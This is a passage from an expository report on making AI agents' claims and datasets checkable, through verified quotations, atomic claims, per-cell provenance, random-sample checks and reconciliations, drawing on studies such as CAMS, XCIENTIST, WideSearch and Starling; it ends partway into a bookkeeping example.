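Yang and colleagues count the first three groups as grounded in the papers, which gives 92.7%. That figure is generous, since a checker who pasted the passages into a search box would find fewer than one in four. Results varied between collections. In one, the search failed to find almost a quarter of the passages. In another, the system credited 17% of the passages that did exist to the wrong paper.

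The 24.1% here and the 88% for CAMS aren't directly comparable. CAMS used a stronger model, told it to copy word for word, and worked on news articles, whose text is probably cleaner than text extracted from scientific PDFs. With a weaker model, CAMS found about 90% of quotations in total instead of 97%. In both systems, some quotations were not in the source. Searching the source for each quotation takes almost no compute, so an agent can do it before delivery and repair or remove any quotations it doesn't find.

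### What a genuine quotation leaves open

Finding a quoted passage by searching the document shows only that the words appear there. The passage may still not support the claim, which is another form of the claim-to-artefact gap.

Yang and colleagues asked seven researchers to assess the system's findings. One finding was that carbon dioxide above 10% reduces the growth of algae, but the highest level tested in the cited paper was exactly 10%. Searching the paper for the quoted passage could not reveal this overstatement, because the passage was there. Another researcher found it implausible that a method had classified cases with 99% accuracy, although the system had reported the paper's claim faithfully.

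An exact quotation can also leave out something important. If the full sentence in the contract begins "Unless raw material costs rise by more than 10%", quoting only "the supplier may not raise prices before 31 March 2028" is misleading, even though the words match exactly. The program may also find the right words in the wrong place, for instance when an annual report contains "revenue rose 5%" once for Europe and once for Asia. This happened with 4% of the quotations in Guan's test.

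Choosing quotations before writing does not always prevent such problems. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose quotations first. Human raters judged between 86% and 94% of the quotations genuine, depending on the set of questions. But the answers sometimes disagreed with the chosen quotations, and the researchers added a second round of training to reduce this. In CAMS, the model writes each claim together with its quotation, and about 10% of the time, before any filtering, the quotation failed to support the claim.

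### Splitting a sentence into claims

A sentence often makes several claims, and a quotation may support only one of them. An atomic claim is a single claim that can be judged true or false on its own.

Guan gives the example of a set of news articles about a US drug recall. An ordinary AI summary of the articles stated that regulators had issued a Class I recall, the most severe kind, linked an impurity in the drug to an outside solvent supplier, and urged patients to consult their doctors. It cited three paragraphs of one article for all of these claims. Checking the claims separately gives a different result for each.

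| Claim | What the articles contain |
|---|---|
| Regulators classified the recall as Class I | Three articles state this |
| The impurity came from an outside solvent supplier | The company said so, but another article reports that investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio |
| Patients should talk to a doctor before they stop taking the drug | The advice is in an article that the summary did not cite |

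A checker who opened the cited paragraphs would find the recall and the supplier, and might well approve the whole summary. Checking the claims one at a time makes the missing advice much harder to overlook. But even reading the whole cited article wouldn't reveal the disagreement about the plant, which appears only when someone compares the articles.

Splitting also creates problems, because a sentence usually depends on the sentences around it. Suppose a January 2026 article about a company called Acme contains the words "Sales fell 12% last year". As a separate claim, this doesn't identify the company or the year. The agent therefore has to add those details and write "Acme's sales fell 12% in 2025", a step researchers call decontextualization.

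An agent can make mistakes when it fills in a name, time or place that the quoted passage leaves out. For example, it might claim that sales fell 12% in 2026 and quote an article that says "Sales fell 12% last year". The quotation matches the article exactly, so a checker who sees only the claim and the quotation can't tell if the year is wrong. Guan found errors of this kind in 12% of the claims that CAMS extracted. A checker also needs to see the paragraph around the quotation and the date of the document.

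An agent can also add too much detail to a claim. If it adds the company's full legal name, its industry and the chief executive at the time, the checker may have to consult three documents to confirm one sales figure. Guan cites earlier research that found such additions can make a claim impossible to verify.

Some sentences can't be split without losing their meaning. "If returns reach $1M, net revenue will be about $3.9M" makes a single conditional claim. Splitting it at the comma produces "returns reach $1M", which nobody asserted. "Revenue fell because a competitor cut its prices" splits into two statements that may both be true, but the split drops the main claim, that the price cut caused the fall. An agent should keep such sentences whole or list the connection as a separate claim.

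There is no agreed rule for how finely to split a statement into claims. As a practical test, a statement contains at least two claims if a checker could accept one part and reject another.

### How CAMS builds a summary

CAMS works in five stages, collecting claims and their sources first and then writing only from those. Most other systems write a text first and look for sources afterwards, or cite whole documents as they write.

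In the extraction step, the model reads each article and lists its atomic claims, about 21 per article, each with a quotation. The program looks for the quotations as described above and drops any claim whose quotation it can't find.

Articles about the same event repeat each other, so CAMS groups claims that mean the same thing. It first looks for claims with similar wording. Because "30 killed" and "47 killed" are worded alike but mean different things, a second model then checks that each claim follows from the other before CAMS merges them. Without this check, the share of correct pairings falls from 90% to 71%. The same kind of model also looks for claims that contradict each other. In the drug recall, it links the company's explanation to the investigators' finding as a conflict.

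CAMS chooses which groups to include, favouring claims that appear in several articles and are supported by their own quotations. It avoids repeating what it has already selected. When two selected groups conflict, it includes both sides.

In the writing step, the model receives only the selected claims, each with a short label, and has to end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. A stored table links each label to its source passages. For example, the sentence about the Class I recall has one label, which the table links to passages in three articles.

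In the verification stage, another model checks whether the cited spans support the sentence. It then splits the sentence into facts and checks each one, which can reveal an unsupported clause in an otherwise supported sentence. If a sentence fails, CAMS tries to repair it up to twice and deletes it if it still fails. When Guan removed this stage, the share of claims that human raters judged fully supported fell from 89% to 83%.

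CAMS guarantees that every sentence in the summary links to at least one real passage in a source, however badly the models perform. It keeps only claims whose quotations it has found and deletes any sentence without a valid label. A system that looks for sources after writing the summary can't guarantee such a link. When Guan modified CAMS to work that way and changed nothing else, 11% of the sentences had no citation.

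CAMS guarantees that the checker always has a short passage to read, but not that the passage supports the sentence, so the checker still needs to read it. The model may have misread the passage or filled in the wrong name, the program may have found the wrong occurrence of the words, the grouping may have merged two different claims, and the verifying model may have approved a bad match. Guan lists these possible errors and measures how often most of them occur.

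Collecting the claims first helps most when the evidence is spread over several articles. For facts that at least two articles reported, CAMS identified 64% of the supporting articles, compared with 38% for a system that cites short spans without grouping them. Adding a second citation to everything reached 57%, but only 55% of those citations were correct, compared with 75% for CAMS. On 245 news stories with known disagreements between sources, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, while the short-span system did so for 22% and an ordinary model that cited whole passages did so for 18%.

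### How long a claim takes to check

Guan also measured checking time, which few studies do. Three graduate students in computational linguistics judged 255 claims from each of three systems. Each screen showed a claim and the text cited for it, and the student decided whether that text alone fully supported the claim. The students didn't know which system had produced each claim. Guan paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush. The length of the cited text is in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

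| What the system cites | Cited text per claim | Mean time | Median time | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 95 tokens | 31 s | 27 s | 68% |
| Short spans | 34 tokens | 14 s | 13 s | 82% |
| Spans linked to claims (CAMS) | 22 tokens | 9 s | 8 s | 89% |

Checking a claim took less than a third as long with CAMS as with passage citations. Citing short spans instead of passages accounted for 17 of the 22 seconds saved, and this can be done without CAMS. The other five seconds may be due to the links between claims and spans, or simply to CAMS citing about a third less text than the short-span system.

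The students checked different claims for each system, so the claims themselves may explain some of the difference. More of CAMS's claims were fully supported, and confirming a good match may be quicker than looking for support that isn't there.

The times also exclude finding the passage and reading around it, because the students couldn't open the rest of the article. In practice, checking a citation to a whole passage may take more than 31 seconds, because the reader has to find the passage first. A careful reader of a CAMS summary will sometimes need more than nine seconds too, for example to check which year "last year" refers to.

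The study doesn't show what share of errors the students caught, because it used their majority verdict as the standard and had no separate record of which claims were wrong.

CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as an ordinary model that summarises the articles in one step, and it takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. It saves 22 seconds on each claim someone checks, so checking three claims makes up for the extra 65 seconds. If CAMS reads the articles in parallel, it takes about 35 seconds, and checking two claims is enough.

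This comparison is with the slowest alternative. The short-span system takes 28 seconds per summary, so CAMS takes 47 seconds longer and saves the reader only five seconds per claim. A reader would have to check ten claims to save time overall, and CAMS costs about three times as much to run. However, a second of computer time is usually worth far less than a second of a checker's time, especially if the checker can do something else while the agent works. For a summary that people only skim, faster checking doesn't justify either system's extra cost.

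All of this comes from one study of English-language news and may not hold for legal contracts or medical records. News articles state most facts in a sentence or two, while the meaning of a contract clause can depend on a definition 40 pages earlier.

### How much text to cite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that asking an agent to cite single sentences can make its citations worse, though short spans may be faster to check.

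Researchers gave four open models long documents and questions about them. They divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the model had to cite the chunks that supported each statement in its answer. An AI judge then scored whether each cited chunk was relevant and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement. The judge agreed with human raters on 81% of a sample of 200 statements.

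A model that cites bigger chunks also cites more text, which would give it an unfair advantage, so the researchers compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text. The smallest chunks did not score best in any of the 16 comparisons. The best size was usually four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. The best size scored between 2% and 97% higher than the smallest chunks, with a median of 40%. The answers were about equally correct at every chunk size.

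A correct answer can have a bad citation. In one example, the question was about a family relationship of a man named Alberic III. When each sentence was a separate chunk, the model cited the sentence with his name but not the sentences that stated the relationship. Using whole paragraphs as chunks kept this evidence together.

Some of the gain comes from how the judge scored relevance. It counted a chunk as relevant if any sentence in it was, which favours paragraphs over sentences. Wang and colleagues reply that the other half of the score, whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement, does not favour big chunks this way. That half usually peaked below the largest chunk size, so bigger isn't always better, but this doesn't fully remove the advantage of paragraphs over sentences.

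Grouping statements by the amount of text cited may also exaggerate the problem. In the group where models cited 8 to 15 sentences, models using single-sentence chunks had picked about nine separate sentences per statement, and such statements may be harder to support. But the researchers also used half of the questions to choose the best chunk size for each type of task, then tested it on the other half without this grouping. The scores were still 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences.

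The study didn't measure how long people take to check each kind of citation, so it doesn't contradict Guan's timings. When a model cites nine sentences scattered through a document and only about a third are relevant, checking will be slow however short each sentence is. The researchers had a similar impression when rating the sample themselves. With chunks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation, and with chunks of 16 or more, finding the relevant part became the main task.

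CAMS avoids part of the problem because its model copies the words it needs, instead of choosing from numbered sentences, and writes the missing context into the claim. An agent without such a system can get some of the same benefit by citing a paragraph and highlighting the key sentence. The checker can start at the highlight and use the rest of the paragraph to find out who "he" is and when "last year" was. People may read only the highlighted part and trust it too much, a risk discussed in a later section.

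### Quoting or paraphrasing

An agent also has to decide how much of its text should be quotations. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compares five forms of answer, from a plain list of source excerpts to free text that may contain uncited claims. The three forms in between are answers built from quotations, answers that reword the quotations without adding or removing anything, and answers that may shorten them and draw conclusions.

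GPT-4 wrote answers in each form except the list of excerpts. The study also tested Google's Gemini, as it worked in August and September 2024, and a system in which GPT-4 answered without sources and another service found citations afterwards. The questions covered web searches, medical advice, explanations for children and problems that require combining several sources. Thirty-one online workers judged the answers to 480 questions and checked whether the citations supported each sentence.

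Sentences with quotations were the fastest to check. Rewording the quotations added more than 40% to the checking time, and sentences whose citations were found after they were written took about three times as long as quotations. Readers only have to make sure that the agent hasn't taken a quotation out of context, but for a paraphrase they also have to compare its meaning with that of the original sentence.

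Support also weakened. The cited sources fully supported only 43.4% of sentences in the answers with citations found afterwards, and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Current systems probably do better, but rewording takes longer to check for reasons that have little to do with model quality.

People find answers built from quotations less useful, which is a serious drawback. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors but never said whether they did. The version that could draw conclusions began with "No" and then named an Argentine director and a British one. Readers of the quotations have to do the reasoning themselves, and the measured checking time doesn't include the time this takes.

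The times are also per sentence, and quotations can make an answer much longer. GPT-4's answer to how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar was nine sentences long with quotations and four without. When quotations lengthen an answer, the percentage of time saved will be smaller for the whole answer than for each sentence.

An agent can combine the two forms by stating a claim in its own words and quoting the evidence exactly beneath it. It can answer "No" and then quote the two sentences that identify the directors' countries. In the contract review, it can state that prices are fixed until the end of March 2028 and then quote the clause. The reader gets a direct answer, and the checker can compare it with the original wording. The quotation is worth the extra line when a single word can matter, as in a contract clause or a dose in a medical guideline.

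### Claims about an agent's own research

Some claims rest on work the agent did itself. For example, an AI research system may report that its new method improved a forecast, and the evidence is a mixture of papers, code and experimental results. No single quotation can support such a claim, but the agent can still link each claim to its evidence.

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, 2026) built a research system called XCIENTIST that keeps these links as it works. They distinguish three connections a checker may need to confirm. A paper the system cites must contain the finding attributed to it. The code that ran must implement the method described in the report. The experiments must support the conclusion, including its scope and certainty.

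The second connection is easy to lose when an agent revises its plan. In one project, the system was supposed to improve an existing traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first version replaced the model instead. A report that attributed the result to "corrections added to the existing model" would have been false even if all its numbers were correct. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

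The researchers compared XCIENTIST with three other AI research systems on three projects. An automated audit with a fixed budget examined each system's main claims and classified each connection as supported, mismatched or impossible to verify from the records. The audit couldn't verify 7.2% of XCIENTIST's 362 connections. For the other three systems, the share ranged from 41.8% to 58.6%.

The team gave all 198 unresolved claims to a stronger AI model that could also search the web, and most turned out to be correct.

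| | XCIENTIST | Other three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved after the first audit | 26 | 172 |
| Supported after a wider search | 22 | 113 |
| Mismatch found | 1 | 34 |
| Still unresolved | 3 | 25 |

Good records therefore helped mainly by sparing checkers the wider search. They also matter for accuracy, because about one in five of the unresolved claims from the other systems turned out to contain a mismatch. A missing record doesn't prove that a claim is false, but a checker can't safely ignore it.

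The comparison favours XCIENTIST in some ways, since its developers designed the audit around the connections that the system was built to record. The systems also made different claims, and some claims are easier to document than others. The labels were uncertain too. When people reviewed 20 selected cases, they kept 14 labels and changed six to "supported", five of them after finding records that the automated audit lacked. The researchers also didn't test which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference.

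Links can also show that a claim is too strong. In another of the projects, XCIENTIST built a memory system that answered questions better than an existing one while using 64.2% less text per question. The records showed that some of the tests needed to separate the effects of its components were never run, so the results supported a claim about the whole system but not about which component caused the improvement.

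### Showing the evidence in steps

A dozen passages may be relevant to a single claim, and showing them all at once would overwhelm the reader. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that reveals the evidence gradually, for use with an AI system that answers scientific questions from published papers.

The reader clicks on a cited sentence, and the interface lists its atomic claims. When the reader chooses a claim, coloured bars show how many passages support it and how many contradict it. The passages come from all the papers cited in the answer, not just those cited in that sentence. The bars also distinguish papers that provide the evidence from papers that only refer to another study. The reader can open the list of passages and jump from a passage to its place in the original PDF, where a short note explains how it relates to the claim.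 If the passage refers to another study, the reader can open the relevant passages from that study too.

This last step deals with a common weakness of citations, which is that the cited source may only repeat the claim. For example, an agent may cite a review article for the claim that using AI reduces the diversity of people's ideas. The review may contain a sentence that agrees, but the experiment is in another paper. A checker who reads only the review therefore confirms that someone else made the claim, but doesn't see the evidence for it.

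Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, tried the interface. Each had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim with it, and ten minutes for another claim with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect what they had read. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims. The average grade was 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. The claims students rewrote after using the interface were also more specific and more faithful to the evidence.

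The median participant used the links 20 times to open a passage in its original paper. One participant said the interface made it easier to see both sides, whereas with the chatbot they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. Eight participants mentioned both supporting and contradicting evidence in a rewritten claim, six of them after using the interface.

The study shows that people understood the evidence better after the same amount of time. It can't show whether the interface saves time, because the time was fixed at ten minutes. The researchers tested the interface as a whole, so it is unclear which steps helped. The prototype was also too slow for everyday use, and the researchers had to look up some papers by hand.

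The interface searches only the papers the answer cites and the studies those papers refer to. If the agent left out papers that contradict its answer, the bar for contradicting evidence may be empty, and a reader could easily conclude that no such evidence exists.

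## Where each row of a dataset came from

Nearly every cell in a dataset is a claim. Suppose a research team asks an agent for a table of 5,000 European companies that gives each company's revenue, number of employees and founding year. The agent reads company registers, trade directories and annual reports, fills in 15,000 cells and adds a list of the 300 sources it used.

If a dataset comes with only a list of its 300 sources, someone checking one company's revenue has to work out which source contains it. With nothing to narrow the search, they would open about 150 sources on average. They also can't tell from the list whether a value has no source at all.

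*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) gave agents 200 tasks of filling in a table from the web. People doing such tasks by hand took 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages on average. In one task, an agent entered a minimum grade average of 3.0 for a Harvard master's programme, using a figure from the University of Houston's website. In another, an agent found no June 2025 entrance fee for a national park and made up a fee of $15. If each cell had its source beside it, a checker would see a University of Houston web address next to the Harvard figure and no source next to the $15.

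Provenance is the record of where a value came from and what happened to it since. One record per row is enough if the row comes from a single document, as when each row summarises one study. If a row's revenue comes from an annual report and its employee count from a register, each cell needs its own record. Thousands of records would make the table unreadable, so the agent can keep them on a second sheet or show them on request. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which clicking a cell opens a card for each source. The card shows the source's address, the exact text, and the entity, date and unit that the system extracted.

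### Where, why and how

Database researchers distinguish several kinds of provenance. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished between the place a value was copied from and the inputs that justify its presence in a result. In 2007, Green and colleagues added a third kind, which describes how the inputs combine. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain all three with data from a travel website.

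| Label | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| S | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| M | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |

A query retrieves the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. It joins the agency and tour tables by pairing each agency with the tours listed under the same name, and returns "BayTours, 415-1200".

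*Where-provenance* identifies the cell that supplied a value. For example, if a wrong phone number came from row A, then row A needs correcting. According to *Language-integrated provenance* (2016), people commonly want this information to find the source of an incorrect or surprising value.

*Why-provenance* lists each combination of rows that is enough to put BayTours in the result. The combinations here are {A, S} and {A, M}. If the Santa Cruz tour does not exist, the Monterey tour still justifies the row. If neither exists, BayTours should not be in the result, even though its name and phone number are correct.

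*How-provenance* represents the combinations as a formula, A·S + A·M. Multiplication means the query used the rows together, and addition means there was more than one way to get the result. Replacing every letter with 1 gives 2, the number of times BayTours appears if the query doesn't remove duplicates. An agent that counted agencies from that output would count BayTours twice.

In the company table, where-provenance identifies the source of the revenue figure. Why-provenance would include the register entry showing that the company is headquartered in Europe. If the agent records only the source of the revenue, the checker can confirm the number but not that the company belongs in the table.

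According to *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), where-provenance connects a value only to exact copies of it. If an agent converts revenue from Swedish kronor to euros, the number in the table is not a copy of any source value, so the record has to include the calculation.

### What to record for each value

Suppose one row gives the 2025 revenue of a fictional company, Nordvik Solar, as €41.4M. A full record for that cell might look like this.

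| Field | Entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Nordvik annual report 2025, page 12 | An unreliable source, or one about something else |
| Saved copy and hash | nordvik_2025.pdf, hash 7c1e… | A change to the source after the agent read it |
| Quoted passage | "Group revenue in 2025 was SEK 460 million" | A misread value, year, unit or scope |
| Retrieval date | 2 October 2026 | A figure that is out of date |
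| Transformation | 460 million × 0.09 = €41.4M | A wrong exchange rate or a slip in the arithmetic |
| Merging | A name-matching script combined "Nordvik AB" and "Nordvik Solar AB"; nobody confirmed it | Two companies treated as one, or one company listed twice |

The €41.4M is probably the parent company's revenue, and Nordvik Solar's own revenue is unknown. The quotation gives revenue for the whole group, and the last field shows that a script combined the parent with what may be its subsidiary. The address, arithmetic and date all look fine, and a checker who saw only the source address could easily find "460 million" in the report and approve the cell.

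As with quotations in a report, a passage cited for a value can be genuine without supporting it. In one case in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an AI model correctly judged that research supported a claim about nerve cell death, but cited a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes.

Units need particular attention because a correct number with the wrong unit can be off by a factor of a thousand. When Liu and colleagues tested how well models extract figures from web pages, Claude Sonnet 5 got the value right 99% of the time, the unit 95.5% and the supporting evidence 95%. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95%, 88% and 89.5%. The agent should therefore include the unit in the passage it quotes, and if the unit appears only in a table heading, it should quote the heading too.

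A value that takes several steps to compute needs more than one line of arithmetic to show where it came from. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, stores a trace with each computed reference answer. The trace contains the intermediate values and their sources, the unit conversions, and any adjustment for companies whose financial years end in different months.

The agent also needs a rule for when it finds nothing. *BatteryLake* (2026) describes an agent that collects information about battery experiments. Its instructions forbid it to fill gaps from general knowledge, for example by guessing a battery's chemistry from the dataset's name. If the agent quotes evidence that is not in the source, the program empties the field. This leaves more blanks, but a blank marked "not found" is much safer than an invented value.

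Keeping the evidence for each row needn't cost much. *Self-Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system of AI agents that built six datasets from 22.5 million biomedical papers. Together the datasets contain about 6.3 million records, each with the paper's identifier and a supporting passage. The average cost was about a tenth of a cent per record.

### When sources disagree

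The agent will often find different values for the same cell, and it helps the checker to know why. Liu and colleagues describe four causes, and their system handles each differently. If the agent picked up a figure for the wrong entity, such as the world instead of the United States, the system drops it. If the agent misread a number or unit, the system extracts the figure again. If the column heading is ambiguous, the system asks the user what it means. In one example, 116.8 GW is total solar capacity, while 32.5 GW is the capacity added in a year. If the sources really contradict each other, the system shows the user the contradiction with the competing sources.

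Combining values that agree can also mislead. If one source gives "more than 3", another 3.5 and a third 3.54, the system treats them as compatible and displays 3.54, the most precise. A reader who sees three sources may think they all confirm 3.54. The separate source cards show that only one does.

The system also gives each source a trust score based on how many references it has, how dense it is in names and numbers, and how neutral its tone is. Liu and colleagues don't present this score as the probability that a claim is correct, and a page that scores well can still give the wrong revenue figure.

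A simple label helps a checker find the doubtful cells. DeepWeb-Bench marks each reference answer as "single" if only one independent source is available, "consistent" if independent sources agree, and "divergent" if they conflict. An agent could label its cells the same way and let the checker filter the table for divergent ones. The difficult part is judging whether sources are independent, since five news sites may have copied one press release.

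When two datasets disagree, people can use the saved passages to find out which is right. Jones and colleagues compared Starling's records with B3DB, a database of whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The comparison covered 1,086 molecules for which Starling had at least three records each. When most of a molecule's records disagreed with the database, people read the supporting documents. They found the database wrong about 214 molecules and Starling wrong about 20, and judged the literature ambiguous for another 78.

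The comparison makes Starling look somewhat better than it is. Starling had several records per molecule, so correct records could override a mistaken one. Nobody checked the molecules on which both sources agreed, so both may have more errors than the comparison found. For single records, two AI judges estimated error rates between 0.6% and 7.8%, depending on the dataset and the judge. Still, the passages saved the researchers from having to search the literature again for each disputed molecule.

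Adding a column to the table resolves some disagreements between sources. How much of a drug reaches the bloodstream can depend on whether the patient has eaten, so two papers can report different values and both be right. If the table had room for only one value per drug, one of the papers would appear to be wrong. The passage supporting a value often includes the missing condition.

### Checking a sample

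Nobody is likely to check all 5,000 rows, but row-level provenance makes it practical to check a random sample. If a share *p* of the rows is wrong, the chance that *n* random rows contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if 60 random rows are all correct, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rows are wrong. With 300 correct rows, the limit falls to about 1%. The size of the table hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

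If checking a row takes one minute with its provenance and ten without, a sample of 60 takes one hour instead of ten.

A 5% limit on the error rate still allows 250 wrong rows in a dataset of 5,000. A single error among the 60 sampled rows raises the limit to nearly 8%. The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If they notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 60 rows puts the limit at about 6%.

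The checker, rather than the agent, should draw the sample after the agent has finished. A spreadsheet's random number function is good enough. If the checker finds an error and the agent repairs it, the checker needs a new sample to estimate the repaired table's error rate.

Random samples often miss rare errors. If five of the 5,000 rows are wrong, a sample of 60 will include none of them about 94% of the time. This may not matter if the errors are small. But if one company accounts for a third of the table's total revenue, a mistake in its row could ruin the analysis, and the sample has only a 1.2% chance of including it. The checker should therefore look at the largest values individually.

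A random sample can also miss errors that come in groups. Suppose a trade directory gives revenue in thousands of euros and the agent reads the figures as euros, which makes 100 rows wrong. A random sample of 60 will include none of these rows about 30% of the time. The checker can instead sort the table by source and check two rows from each of the sources that supplied the most data. If a row from the directory is wrong, the checker can filter for everything from that directory and find all 100. Groups like this are common when agents extract data in bulk. Starling's dataset of links between genes and diseases has about 21 records per paper, so one misread table could affect many rows.

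An agent can also show the checker which cells are uncertain. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that fills tables from clinical trial papers and sends a cell to a reviewer when separate extraction attempts produce different values. On average, 15.6% of cells are sent to review. The reviewer sees the different values side by side and can usually decide without searching the paper. If necessary, the reviewer can click to open the cited page with the value highlighted.

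But separate attempts can make the same mistake, and in Ahuja's tests a model's stated confidence was only a weak guide to which items were right. The safest approach is therefore to check the flagged cells and then a random sample of the rest. If all the cells in a random sample of 60 are correct, the 3/*n* rule applies to the unflagged part of the table. The rule doesn't apply to a sample chosen by source or by how doubtful the cells seemed, because such a sample doesn't represent the whole table.

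### Rows that are missing

Provenance can help a checker find wrong rows, but a missing row has no provenance to inspect. If the agent left out 800 companies, a checker could take a random sample of the 5,000 delivered rows and find no errors.

Agents often leave out items that belong in a dataset. In the 2025 WideSearch tests, the set-up that most often produced a perfect table used several agents running OpenAI's o3. About 67% of the items it delivered were correct, but it supplied only 55% of the items it should have. It completed 5.1% of the tables without any error or omission, compared with 20% for people working alone with any tools they liked.

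Newer systems do much better. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports results on the same tasks for several ways of organising an agent's work. With a basic agent, 82.9% of the delivered items were correct, and the agent found 70.2% of what it should have. The SearchOS system raised these figures to 83.9% and 79.7%, so nearly all of its gain came from finding more items. Only 59% of its rows were entirely correct.

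*Table-as-Search* (2026) scores an agent's choice of entities separately from the values it fills in for them. A checker needs the same separation. They can find wrong rows by checking the table against its sources, but to find missing rows they have to start outside the table. For example, they can pick 60 companies at random from a trade association's member list and look for each one in the table. If all 60 are there, the table is probably missing fewer than 5% of the association's members. It may still be missing companies that never join associations, and for many subjects no such list exists. The next section covers another test, an independent count of how many rows there should be.

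The agent can make the dataset easier to check by delivering its search terms, its rule for including a row, and the candidates it rejected, with reasons. In one WideSearch task, an agent had to list leading universities with their application deadlines and fees, but it searched only for the rankings. A reader could have seen this within seconds from its search terms.

Starling also estimates how much data it is missing. To save time, it reads only passages that pass its filters, such as those that mention both a molecule and the blood-brain barrier. It then takes excluded passages that look highly relevant, and another AI agent judges how many of them contain the data Starling is looking for. Starling aims to keep that share at or below 15%, and if it is higher, Starling changes the filters or adds a new search.

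This test can't find data in papers outside Starling's collection. Starling's blood-brain barrier dataset has about 304,000 records but includes only 44.3% of the molecules in an established benchmark. A checker who judged completeness by the number of rows would have had no reason to suspect that more than half of the benchmark's molecules were missing. Jones and colleagues note that the literature doesn't cover everything in the older databases.

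### Time saved in systematic reviews

The best evidence on how long people take to check extracted data comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. Reviewers copy details such as the number of patients, doses and outcomes from each study into a table.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by a Claude model, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison took place within six reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 items of data. The people who judged the results did not know which method had produced them.

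| | AI with human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the recorded data that was correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, and an average study had about 148 items. The time saved is approximate because the researchers had trouble recording time consistently. The versions of Claude they used are now old, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

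Both methods missed far more data than they recorded wrongly. A checker who sampled only the filled cells would have found fewer than one error per hundred cells and might have approved a table that lacked a tenth of the data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same pattern when models extracted data without human help. The models were usually right about what they reported but often left out important information. Instructions written for the specific task increased the share they found by up to 15%. Blank cells are therefore worth checking too, and the agent can make this easier by recording which pages it searched for each missing value.

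A smaller trial found less benefit. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned five experienced reviewers to work with or without an AI summary on papers about mpox, a viral disease. Across 20 assessments, reviewers took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the researchers estimated that the summary saved 7.9 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. An expert found no errors with either method.

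The study design limited how much time the AI could save. The AI received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably about half of a typical one, and its summary included no supporting passages. The recorded time also included work that reviewers had to do without AI help, which was assessing the paper and proposing a clinical action.

How much checking a table needs also depends on the tool. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared data extracted by Elicit, an AI research tool, with data extracted by a human reviewer. Elicit's data matched the reviewer's in 20.7% of cases and contained more information in 29.3%. In the other half, the two matched only partly or differed. The researchers concluded that a person may need to check the output.

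None of these studies compared a table that has a source for every cell with one that has a single list of sources at the end, so how much time the per-cell sources save is unknown. The closest measurement is from Guan, whose readers saved 22 seconds per claim when they had short linked passages. At that rate, checking a sample of 60 cells would take 22 minutes less. Per-cell sources should save more than that over a single list, because Guan's readers never had to find the source.

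## Control totals, reconciliations and other built-in checks

An independent count can reveal missing rows, which a reader can't find by checking the source beside each cell. If a business register lists 5,800 companies that belong in a table and the agent delivers 5,000 rows, the table is incomplete.

The 5,800 is a control total, a sum or count that someone knows independently and that the deliverable must match. A reconciliation goes further. It matches two independently kept records entry by entry, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and explains every difference. An invariant is a relation that must hold if the work is right, whatever the numbers are. For example:

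- If an agent removes duplicates from a customer list, the rows it delivers plus the rows it removed equal the rows it received.
- The shares of all the companies in a market add up to 100%.
- A company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity.
- An account's opening balance plus the month's movements equals its closing balance.

A program can run any of these checks in a moment, and a person needs little skill to compare two totals. Explaining why the totals differ can take much longer.

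### Six entries and five mistakes

Suppose an agent keeps the books for a small company whose bank account held $2,000 at the start of September. The company had six transactions that month.

| Date | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Payment from a customer | +$1,200 |
| 5 September | Rent | −$800 |
| 9 September | Office supplies | −$60 |
| 14 September | Printer repair | −$450 |
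| 20 September | Payment from a customer | +$900 |
| 27 September | Software | −$150 |

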